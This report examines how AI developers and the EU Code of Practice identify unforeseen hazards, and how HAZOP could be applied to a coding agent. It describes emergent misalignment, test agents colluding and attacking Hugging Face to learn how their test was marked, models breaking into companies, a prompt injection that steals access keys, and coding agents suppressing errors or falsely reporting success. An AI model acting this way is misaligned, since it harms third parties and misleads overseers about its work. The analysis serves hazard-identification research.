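Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave badly on many subjects after further training on a narrow one. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A company that fine-tunes a model for one limited job could therefore make it behave badly on others.

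Researchers were still trying to explain the effect a year later. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity while reading the test questions, before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds up, a developer could anticipate some of the damage, but only after someone had thought to look for it.

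The outcome, a model that acts against its developer's intentions, is an old concern and falls under loss of control. The pathway, in which narrow training leads a model to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, seems to have been new. The nearest older idea is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward, and which OpenAI was already studying a decade ago. Someone who knew about reward hacking would expect a model to cheat at its task, but not to give harmful advice on other subjects. A framework that sorts hazards by capability also has no obvious place for this one, because the narrow training changes the model's tendencies more than its capabilities.

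"Unforeseen" is therefore the best fit, but it is provisional, because a single forgotten paper describing the effect would mean it was an omission.

### How many were unknown unknowns?

Emergent misalignment may be the only one of the five harms that nobody foresaw, and researchers found it by experiment, not through an accident. Someone had named each of the other four beforehand, as analysts had named flooding before Fukushima. Two of those four also had fairly obvious remedies. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, and xAI could have stopped Grok from digitally undressing real people.

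Whether a harm counts as foreseen depends on how closely the earlier description has to match it. OpenAI's list more or less included AI agents escaping from a test, but nobody foresaw that 1,200 agents would leave each other notes in a software store and attack another company to learn how their test was marked. A fairer standard is whether the earlier description would have led a competent reader to change a safeguard. By that standard, sycophancy, the Grok images and Anthropic's open connection were foreseen, and emergent misalignment was not. The Hugging Face attack was only partly foreseen, since OpenAI's entry gave good reason to build a stronger sandbox but little reason to watch for agents talking to each other.

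Hindsight also makes the wider literature look better at foreseeing harms than it was. The critics of OpenAI's framework were right about autonomy, but the same LessWrong commentary called biological weapons by far the biggest of the threats under discussion, and a company following its advice in April 2025 would have put most of its effort there. Writers on AI risk have described so many harms that, after an accident, it is easy to find a passage that fits. A developer reading beforehand has to choose among them without knowing which will matter.

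In a February 2025 statement about its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its framework covered potential "unknown unknowns", or hazards that nobody had thought of, along with cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. The eight categories in the April version do not include unknown unknowns. Their removal probably made no difference to the sycophantic update or the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already named both hazards. After the attack, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

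One candidate in five also can't serve as an estimate of how common unforeseen hazards are, because the sample includes only cases that became public. When a developer lists a hazard and controls it, there is usually no incident to study, so lists look less useful than they are. When nobody recognises a hazard, the people it harms may not connect the harm with AI. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for up to three months, and the company found them only because it had learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure.

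## What must developers do to find risks that are not yet on a list?

Since August 2025, developers that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union have had a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The duty to assess risks implies some searching, because developers cannot assess a risk they have not identified. Most of the detail on how to search is in the Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025.

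Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Other developers have to show compliance another way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

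### From five types of risk to a short list

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the identification process in Measure 2.1. The developer first lists risks that could come from the model and be systemic, working from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and uses this analysis to select the systemic ones.

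Developers must list four "specified" risks whatever the analysis shows. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must consider three kinds of information when compiling the list. The first is research that is not tied to one model, such as literature reviews and forecasts. The second is what they know about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The third is relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC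 begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can therefore bring a new hazard to every signatory's attention without an amendment to the Code, though a developer may consider the warning and still leave the hazard out.

In the Code, "risk" usually means an outcome, such as a chemical attack. The Code calls hazards "systemic risk sources" and brings in pathways later, through scenarios. Its list of outcomes is very open, since almost any large harm is a risk to society as a whole. It also gives examples that developers must draw on, including public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. Two harms that developers handled badly in their own lists, the sycophantic version of ChatGPT and the Grok images, are close to examples in the Code.

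The list of sources is also "non-exhaustive", according to Samwald and colleagues. Its 37 entries include 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of a model's access or surroundings. It covers the context of use better than most company frameworks do, and it includes collusion with other AI models, interactions between models, and poor infrastructure security. A developer that worked through these entries before July 2026 would have had reason to ask what its test agents might do together, but would still have had to think of the shared software service.

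### Three conditions that shorten the list

A candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it has three essential characteristics from the Act's definition. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the businesses and users downstream of the model. Other characteristics, such as speed or irreversibility, strengthen the case but are not required.

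These conditions can exclude a risk that the Code itself gives as an example. Simpler software can also make fake nude images from photographs of people, so a developer could argue that the harm from Grok was not specific to the most advanced models and exclude it. An opponent could reply that only a capable chatbot inside a large social network could produce such images on that scale. When these lists are unclear, the Code directs developers to interpret them in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. This favours the opponent but does not settle the matter.

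When a developer removes a risk from its list, other laws may still protect the public. For example, Verdict reports that an EU prohibition on AI-generated non-consensual sexual content takes effect on 2 December 2026. The conditions cause more problems with new hazards. Showing that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities requires knowing which capability produces it, and nobody may know that about a behaviour researchers first noticed last month. A developer could respond to that doubt by keeping the risk or removing it. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle, especially where poor data prevent a complete assessment, so the better reading is that an uncertain candidate should stay on the list.

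The AI Office would struggle to notice if a developer did the opposite. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the office a Model Report that describes how the signatory identified risks and justifies its account of the risks it found. But Measure 7.3 does not expressly require the signatory to name the candidate risks it rejected.

### Scenarios and pathways

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk on the final list, and leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the safety organisation SaferAI, reproduces an example from Meta in which the outcome is an automated break-in, from start to finish, at a company whose network follows best security practice. The scenario describes the target and the attacker's aim, such as a ransom, and Meta then lists the capabilities a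 model would need. According to SaferAI, only Meta and xAI publish scenarios or causal pathways as concrete as this.

Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Developers must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. But they must also build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2. If the scenarios for loss of control all involve a single model that escapes its developer's control, even an excellent method will only describe that case in more detail. To include agents that help each other, modellers would have to draw on the other sources they must consider, such as test results, near misses or outside research.

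### Open-ended testing

Measure 3.2 is the Code's most direct instruction to look for surprises. It requires developers to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". However, the measure belongs to the analysis stage, which developers carry out separately for each risk they have already identified. The stated purpose of the testing is to understand that risk better, so a team assessing cyber offence must look for unexpected behaviour relevant to cyber offence. Developers have no clear duty to test a model without a particular risk in mind, though such testing is the kind most likely to have revealed emergent misalignment.

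The Code can reasonably be read more broadly. Its glossary describes model evaluation as a technique for every stage of risk assessment, and identification is one of those stages. Samwald and colleagues also expect developers to repeat the steps of the analysis where necessary, and anything relevant they learn about the model has to go into the next list of candidates. METR (2025), in a model framework built on the Code, describes the aim of open-ended testing as discovering unexpected behaviours and properties, without tying it to a named risk. The Code would support a conscientious developer that followed this broader reading, but one that wanted to do the minimum could test only for the risks on its list. It would then find a new risk only by chance, while looking for something else.

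### The exemption for similar models

Under Measure 3.5, developers normally have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning. This duty does not apply to any risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI also applies the exemption to its Model Reports. Every six months it checks whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and it does not consider one necessary for a model that qualifies.

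Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The developer must have carried out risk identification and must not reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from the reference model's. The new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And the developer must have no reasonable grounds, including any known difference between the models, to expect a materially greater risk.

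This is sensible for hazards that people understand. If a developer fixes a few bugs in a model and its biology scores do not change, repeating the full outside testing would waste effort. But two of the conditions depend on what the developer can foresee, and benchmarks mostly measure capabilities that somebody has already thought to test. Suppose the Code had been in force before anyone knew of emergent misalignment, and a developer had trained a version of its model on insecure code. The new version might well have scored no higher on any benchmark, and it could have met all three conditions. Outside evaluators, who might have noticed the change, would then have lost their right of access.

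The reference model may not have had much scrutiny either. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference without going through the Code's identification process, provided that its developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Developers must add a safety margin for uncertainty about the reference model and errors in measurement. This margin helps when a benchmark is noisy, but not when a scenario was missed for both models.

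### What companies have promised in writing

SaferAI's assessment, first published in December 2025, covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks as they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It scores each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The median score was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification. OpenAI had the highest identification score, at 32%, and three companies tied for the lowest, at 7%. A company that matched the best score on every identification criterion would have reached 47%.

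Companies scored lowest on searching for new kinds of risk. Nine scored 0% for committing to a process for finding them, chiefly open-ended red teaming (deliberately probing a system to make it fail), and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company did much better on using red-teaming results to update its risk models.

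Companies did somewhat better on looking for new risks after release. Meta described periodic exercises and workshops to think through new threats, and was prepared to add new domains to its assessment. It scored 50% for this process and 75% for feeding discoveries back into its risk model. But the reviewers noted that this feedback happens only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, by which time the hazard is well advanced. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed misuse incidents and updated threat modelling as sources for monitoring, but in version 3.0 it replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

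OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, included a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", meant to identify new categories of risk and add them as they emerged. The April 2025 version left it out. So developers can write such a commitment despite the low scores, but the scores do not show whether the workstream ever found anything.

SaferAI's scores also measure only what companies have committed to on paper. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave it no credit because the practice is not in Anthropic's framework and might have been a one-off experiment. The scores could also overstate what a company does, since xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had promised. The reviewers did not judge the quality of the processes. Their benchmark is deliberately aspirational and comes from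 a risk framework whose lead author also worked on the assessment, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. An exact figure such as 16% therefore deserves little weight. It is harder to dismiss the finding that twelve companies had written almost nothing about how they would discover a risk outside their existing categories.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Most of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and few explain why they chose those areas. OpenAI does publish the five criteria it uses to decide which capabilities to track.

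The "severe" criterion excludes most individual harms, such as bad personal advice from a chatbot. "Net new" excludes harms that people could already cause with older tools. The Code similarly excludes risks that are not specific to the most advanced models, so both can omit a familiar harm that AI has made common. "Instantaneous or irremediable" excludes damage that builds up slowly and that people could later repair, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. "Measurable" can exclude a new hazard because nobody has yet built a test for it.

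The first complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that the OpenAI policy it describes covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong, and requires a particular threat model for each. Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories and greater attention to emerging threats.

The best argument for the criteria is that tracking a hazard has consequences. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), for instance, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It could be this cautious because it had already defined "critical" and built tests for it. If OpenAI tracked every hazard that anyone had suggested,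 it would have to write many thresholds that it could not test, and its staff would have less time to work on the risk of biological weapons. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders argue that a particular hazard meets them.

A hazard that fails OpenAI's criteria can still be studied as a research category. According to The Decoder, OpenAI studies these categories to develop threat models and tests for them, so a hazard that is hard to measure today could qualify later. But OpenAI must first have recognised it as a candidate. SaferAI's reviewers add that OpenAI publishes its criteria but doesn't explain which ones each excluded category fails.

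Cohere, a Canadian developer, gave a weaker reason for leaving out some risks. It set aside radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, and self-replication because, it said, studies of their likelihood were methodologically immature and often lacked clear threat models. That is a fair description of the research, but research on new hazards is nearly always immature at first.

The Code also provides for risks that nobody can yet measure well. Developers normally have to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, but if tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the specified four, they may use other acceptance criteria. A developer can therefore keep a newly found hazard on its list before anyone has a test for it.

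### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as a public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. To identify risks, the company draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, an industry body and governments. The resulting four categories are the Code's four specified risks, in places almost word for word. OpenAI does not name any other risks it considered, though it may do so in the fuller version that goes to the AI Office. In public, the search for other risks under Measure 2.1 has therefore added none to the Code's list.

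The fixed half did lead OpenAI to bring back persuasion, which it had dropped a year earlier, as harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. It publishes tables of tiers for the other three specified risks but not for this one, which fits awkwardly with the Code's requirement of measurable tiers for all of them. Requiring developers to write about a risk they would rather handle elsewhere does not give them a method for assessing it.

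SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI left out the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because the older policy was more comprehensive. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what either Anthropic or OpenAI now promises European regulators.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies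 and covered copyright and training data. Neither set treated risk identification as a separate topic, though external evaluations and monitoring might reveal an unlisted hazard.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a checklist for assigning those responsibilities. Measure 2.1 needs the same kind of interpretation, especially on whether a developer must keep a record of the candidate risks it rejects and whether it must test a model for risks that are on nobody's list. Mondaq notes that the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient, and its testers would not have to start from the developer's categories.

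## How would a guided hazard study such as HAZOP work on a general-purpose model?

The Code of Practice requires developers to look for risks but does not prescribe a technique. One well-established option is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers in the chemical industry were using by the 1970s. A team goes through a design one piece at a time and applies a fixed set of prompts, such as "more" or "reverse", to imagine how each piece could depart from the designers' intent. The team does this for every piece, including the ones nobody was worried about. HAZOP's usefulness for a general-purpose model depends mostly on whether someone can supply a description of the model for the team to go through piece by piece.

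### The procedure

The standard guide is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A trained leader runs the study with specialists from several disciplines and, preferably, a record-keeper. The team divides the system into parts, usually called nodes, so that it can state each node's design intent, meaning what the node is supposed to do. Nodes tend to be smaller in more complex or dangerous systems. The team then picks the attributes that matter for each node, such as flow, temperature or destination, and the IEC concedes that this choice is partly subjective.

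Next, the team combines an attribute with a guide word to get a deviation, such as "less flow". For each deviation, it records the possible causes and consequences. In the University of Idaho's outline, the team also judges whether the existing safeguards are adequate before it suggests any action. It then moves on to the next guide word, and eventually to the next attribute and node.

The guide words in the table come from *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), which adapts them from the standard's first edition. The invented examples concern a pipe that carries coolant to a chemical reactor.

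| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | No coolant arrives |
| More | Too much of something measurable | The coolant flows too fast |
| Less | Too little of something measurable | The coolant flows too slowly |
| As well as | The intended result, plus something extra | The coolant arrives with oil in it |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result | The coolant lacks its anti-corrosion additive |
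| Reverse | The opposite of the intended result | The reactor's contents flow back up the pipe |
| Other than | Something else entirely | A solvent arrives instead of coolant |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Coolant arrives an hour ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Coolant arrives an hour behind schedule |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Coolant flows before the operators shut the drain |
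| After | Too late in the sequence | Coolant flows only after the reaction has started |

The guide words are meant to stimulate the team's imagination. Suppose the family with the electric scooter had studied the hall socket, whose design intent is to power a lamp. Applying "as well as" to what the socket powers would make someone ask what else is plugged into it, and somebody would remember the scooter, even though the guide word has no reference to batteries or fire. But if the family had drawn only the rooms with a cooker or a heater, nobody would have asked about the hall.

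### Trials on robots and learned systems

Guiochet wanted to use HAZOP on robots that work close to people. He had difficulty choosing the attributes, so he took them from diagrams in UML, a notation that software engineers use to draw how a system behaves. One of his robots is a motorised walking frame that helps patients stand up, and one condition for that task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is somewhere else, and may fall. Applying six guide words to the task's nine conditions gives 54 deviations. He also applied guide words to messages between the robot and the people around it, which produced deviations such as a message reaching the wrong recipient or more recipients than intended.

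He reports on three projects, the walking frame and two factory robots. In each, one analyst did most of the work, a second person revised it, and specialists checked the results. None took more than half a person-month. In the largest, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations, judged 152 worth interpreting, and identified 28 hazards.

For the walking frame, a workshop between a safety analyst and robot experts had already produced a preliminary list of six hazards. The guided study found all six and ten more. One of the ten was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet credits this to drawing every scenario of use, which suggests that the diagram contributed as much as the guide words did.

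The trial compared two hazard lists and did not check either against what the robots later did, so it shows only that the method improved on a workshop. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard and that nobody can prove a set of guide words sufficient. He still concludes that his guide words are enough to find all the major hazards, but three projects are weak evidence for that.

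In one factory project in his results, the analyst never used the guide word for messages sent less often than intended, because the diagrams did not say how often any message should be sent. This is relevant to AI because a guide word can be applied only where someone has stated what is intended. Primatech, a consultancy, similarly says the challenge is to define each node's design intent fully. It also claims that the standard guide words can generate any conceivable deviation. That is true only because "other than" covers everything, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category does, and the team still has to think of the specific deviation.

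Systems that contain machine learning are harder to divide into nodes. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. They worked at three levels: the vehicle, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. They also added guide words, including "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered.

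The first two levels gave specific results. Using "no action", the team identified that the vehicle could drift erratically if the camera stops sending data, and proposed an acoustic guidance system as a backup. Using "wrong label", they identified that people could mislabel training images and make the model less accurate. The entries for the inside of the model are vaguer. One lists "wrong outputs" as a latent hazard and "wrong hyperparameter setting" (a poor choice of training settings) as its cause, which a specialist could have written without a study. Qi and colleagues could name a purpose for each block of their model, such as extracting features from an image, but nobody can yet do that for most of the layers of a large language model. Their single case study shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it finds more hazards than another method, because it made no such comparison.

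### A coding agent with six nodes

An AI agent has more steps to diagram than a model alone. Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. A developer sends it a bug report. The agent plans the work, uses tools to edit files and run tests, reads the results, saves notes for later, and passes the fix to a second agent for review. The study team could draw this as six nodes.

| Node | Design intent |
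|---|---|
| Instruction | A developer's request tells the agent what to fix |
| Plan | The agent lists steps that stay within the request |
| Tool call | A command goes to a test copy of the software and can change nothing else |
| Tool result | The full output comes back to the agent, as information only |
| Memory | The agent saves facts about this project for its own later use |
| Hand-off | The fix and an accurate summary go to the reviewing agent |

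Four attributes apply to every node: its content, its authority (what it can make happen), its recipient and its timing. The team uses nine of the guide words and leaves out "before" and "after", which overlap with "early" and "late" here. Six nodes, four attributes and nine guide words give 216 deviations. Some combinations, such as "reverse" applied to timing, mean little, so the team notes this and moves on, while others point to possible hazards.

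The HAZOP guide word "more" can be applied to the authority of a tool result. The agent should treat the result as information, so more authority means that it treats the result as an order. An outsider could cause this by filing a bug report that tells the agent to copy the company's access keys into a public file. If the agent complies, the outsider can use the keys to enter the company's systems. Training the model to ignore such instructions makes this less likely, but storing the keys where the agent cannot read them removes this pathway. Security engineers already know the hazard as prompt injection. It is reassuring that the procedure leads to a known hazard, but this is no evidence that it would lead to a new one.

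The guide word "other than", applied to the recipient of a tool call, describes a command that reaches the wrong system. For example, an agent tries to wipe and rebuild the test database, but a setting from earlier work points to the live one, so it deletes the customers' orders. If the same account controls the backups, the agent may delete those too. The remedy is to give the agent credentials that do not work on the live database. Such mix-ups have happened. One of the real companies that Anthropic's models broke into shared its name with an invented target.

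The last example applies the guide word "part of" to the content of a tool result. The software around the agent trims a long test log and removes the lines that report two failures. The agent sees only passes and writes "all tests pass" in its summary. The reviewing agent relies on the summary, the fix goes live, and customers cannot pay. Because the problem starts at one node and causes harm through another, the team would notice it only by following the consequences past the hand-off. The release system should therefore take the test results directly from the testing software.

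The agent could also be why that information is missing. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, found that agents that could not complete a task often altered their environment, suppressed errors or made unsupported claims of success when they should have halted. A team can use incident records like this to suggest causes beyond faults in the surrounding software.

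### What the study costs

Studying 216 deviations at ten minutes each takes 36 hours. That covers one configuration, meaning one model with one set of tools and permissions. A company that offers two models, five sets of tools and five levels of permission has fifty configurations. Studying them all would take 1,800 hours, about a working year, or five working years of staff time for a team of five.

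These figures are probably too high. If half a person-month is 80 hours, the analyst in Guiochet's largest study spent less than two minutes on each deviation, because most needed only a brief look. At two minutes each, one configuration would take about seven hours, and fifty configurations would take 360 hours. But that analyst worked mostly alone, whereas a conventional HAZOP brings several specialists together so that one can notice what another has missed.

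A sensible team would also study one configuration in full and then revisit only the deviations that a change affects. This works well when the team can tell what a change affects, but even OpenAI did not know at first that two settings were lowering its model's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Language models as assistants

Hazard analysts have tried using language models to help with the analysis. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested the idea on a water heater, using the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They described the heater in plain sentences and asked 78 questions, such as whether switching the heating on too early could make the water dangerously hot. Two analysts then marked every word of the answers.

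Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something both correct and useful, while 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complicated, which was still a very simple machine. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong. The analysts found that wrong explanations sometimes made them think of something useful.

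Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events beyond those in their description, because they wanted answers they could mark consistently. In earlier trials without that sentence, ChatGPT had added others, such as the water freezing in the tank. Their reason was sound, but the instruction meant that the experiment measured how well a model checks listed hazards and did not test whether it could make the list more complete.

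They were using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a related method in which analysts draw who controls what and ask how giving, withholding or mistiming each command could be unsafe. In a newer STPA tool, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the diagram of who controls what. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one unnoticed.

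The same arrangement would suit the coding agent. Software would print the 216 rows, a model would draft the entries, and people would check them. This deals with the risk that a tired team rushes the last fifty rows. It does not deal with a gap in the diagram, because the software only creates rows for what the diagram shows. If a model draws the diagram and leaves something out, the gap will remain even when every row is filled. A finished table may also make the people checking it less likely to look for gaps.

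Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, used a model at a later stage, to suggest protections. They include HAZOP among more than 100 strategies for managing risk when nobody can list every event or estimate its probability. Here too, somebody first has to describe the project's components in detail. They then give a model that description and the strategies, and ask which strategies would protect each component. They report that the raw output is usually infeasible or too complicated, but includes some interesting suggestions for an engineer to sort through.

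### Why the diagram matters so much

HAZOP is strongest at the connections between components, which is where the coding agent fails in the examples. The team applies the guide words to every connection on the diagram, so nobody has to suspect a particular one first.

Nothing prompts the team to consider a connection that is not on the diagram. For example, the coding agent might fetch software packages from a service that it shares with other agents. If the team adds this service as a seventh node, it has 36 more deviations to consider, which takes six hours. Applying "as well as" to the recipient would then lead the team to ask whether other agents could read what this one leaves there. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through such a service before they attacked Hugging Face. Six hours is not much time, but the team will spend it only if someone already thinks the service is worth drawing,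 and deciding that takes some of the knowledge the team hoped to get from the study.

A second limit is that the team considers one deviation at a time. The 216 deviations form 23,220 pairs, which would take 3,870 hours to review at ten minutes each. In practice, the study relies on team members to notice when two deviations are dangerous together.

HAZOP also assumes that harm comes from a departure from the design intent. When a criminal asks an agent to write malware and it writes good malware, every node has worked as its designers intended. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers of self-driving cars had to supplement their older methods for a similar reason, because a car can be dangerous even when it works as designed. A team can reduce the problem by stating whom the system is for and adding "purpose" as a fifth attribute, which adds 54 deviations to examine. Applying the guide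 word "other than" to the purpose of an instruction then raises misuse directly, but the prompt is very broad and the team still has to think of the particular misuse.

Sometimes the team can ask the right question without being able to answer it. Suppose one node is the further training of a model on a narrow task, as in the development level that Qi and colleagues studied. Applying the guide word "as well as" to what the model learns gives the deviation "the model learns the task and something else". A team could have written that down before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment, but could not have said what the something else was. The entry would have been useful only if it had prompted an experiment.

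### A product or a bare model

According to Rausand's teaching material (2005), a HAZOP needs "a rather complete design". The company with the coding agent has such a design, because it chose the tools, set the permissions and knows which database is live. It can write a design intent as precise as "can change nothing except the test copy", and anyone can test whether the agent keeps to it.

A language model with no product around it gives the team almost nothing to divide into parts, because it only takes in text and produces text. Applying the guide word "other than" to the content of the output gives "an answer other than the one intended", which describes every possible harmful answer. McDermid and colleagues explain that looking for deviations works for conventional systems, up to a point, because their scope is tight enough for engineers to say specifically what the system is deviating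 from.

IEC offers a partial way round this, because it allows a team to treat the clauses of a contract as nodes. A developer could do the same with a written description of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If one clause asks the model to be supportive, applying the guide word "more" gives a model that supports whatever the user says, which is close to the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. This exercise would take little effort and be worth doing. But such a document describes how the model should behave, not what it can do, so the exercise would do little to identify a capability that nobody had noticed.

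McDermid and colleagues suggest splitting the work between the developer and the companies that build on its model. The developer would supply general classes of deviation, such as reward hacking or poor performance in conditions unlike those in training. Each company would then work out what these mean for its own product. For example, a carmaker moving a vehicle from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same also mean the same thing. They describe the idea as speculative and say people could not do the work by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They propose tools that inject simulated deviations into a model to test how it responds, and perhaps AI that searches for new classes of deviation.

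This division works only for classes of failure that the developer already knows, because a company cannot ask how its product would be affected by one the developer has not discovered. It also leaves out people who download an open-weight model and use it directly, since they are unlikely to do a hazard study.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to replace the missing diagram. Their "aspect-oriented" hazard analysis starts from a taxonomy of the aspects of an AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances. Assessors go through the aspects much as a HAZOP team goes through nodes. They trace pathways between each aspect and harm to society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their estimates of likelihood and severity.

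For a model developer, this approach has an advantage over HAZOP because it can begin before anyone has built a product. It also makes the assessors consider what the system's tools and access allow. For example, an assessor who came to the coding agent's ability to send messages would have reason to ask who else could read them.

However, an aspect is harder to examine systematically than a node. A tool call has an intended recipient, so a wrong recipient is easy to define. Knowledge of chemistry has no intended behaviour, so assessors have to ask what harm it could contribute to, and that question has no natural stopping point. Assessors also depend on the taxonomy as a HAZOP team depends on its diagram, but a taxonomy is harder to check. An engineer can walk round a chemical plant and look for pipes missing from the drawing, while assessors can only compare their taxonomy with others or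 wait for a model to do something that does not fit.

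## How much do structured hazard studies and risk taxonomies leave out?

Researchers have measured the gaps in hazard studies since at least the 1980s, usually by comparing a study's list of hazards with accident records or a second team's list. They studied chemical plants, hospitals and military equipment, which analysts can describe and have long experience with. A list for a general-purpose AI model probably leaves out more. Even in chemical engineering, *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

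### Hazard studies compared with accidents

Suokas tested HAZOP and one other method in a 1985 Finnish doctoral thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Analysts studied the same system independently, and Suokas compared their results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. According to *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006), HAZOP identified 89% of the hazards that it was meant to look for and that some method in the experiment had found. It identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

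Suokas thought many of the omissions arose because both methods rely on analysts' judgement and do not work through every possibility by a fixed rule. Software-generated tables would reduce this weakness.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, got a lower figure with a different design. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors four methods would have identified if a team had applied them to the whole plant. The methods included HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or step could fail. They estimated that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management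 and information. These figures are judgements, since no team carried out the studies. People who already know how an accident happened may also overestimate how easily a study would have found its causes.

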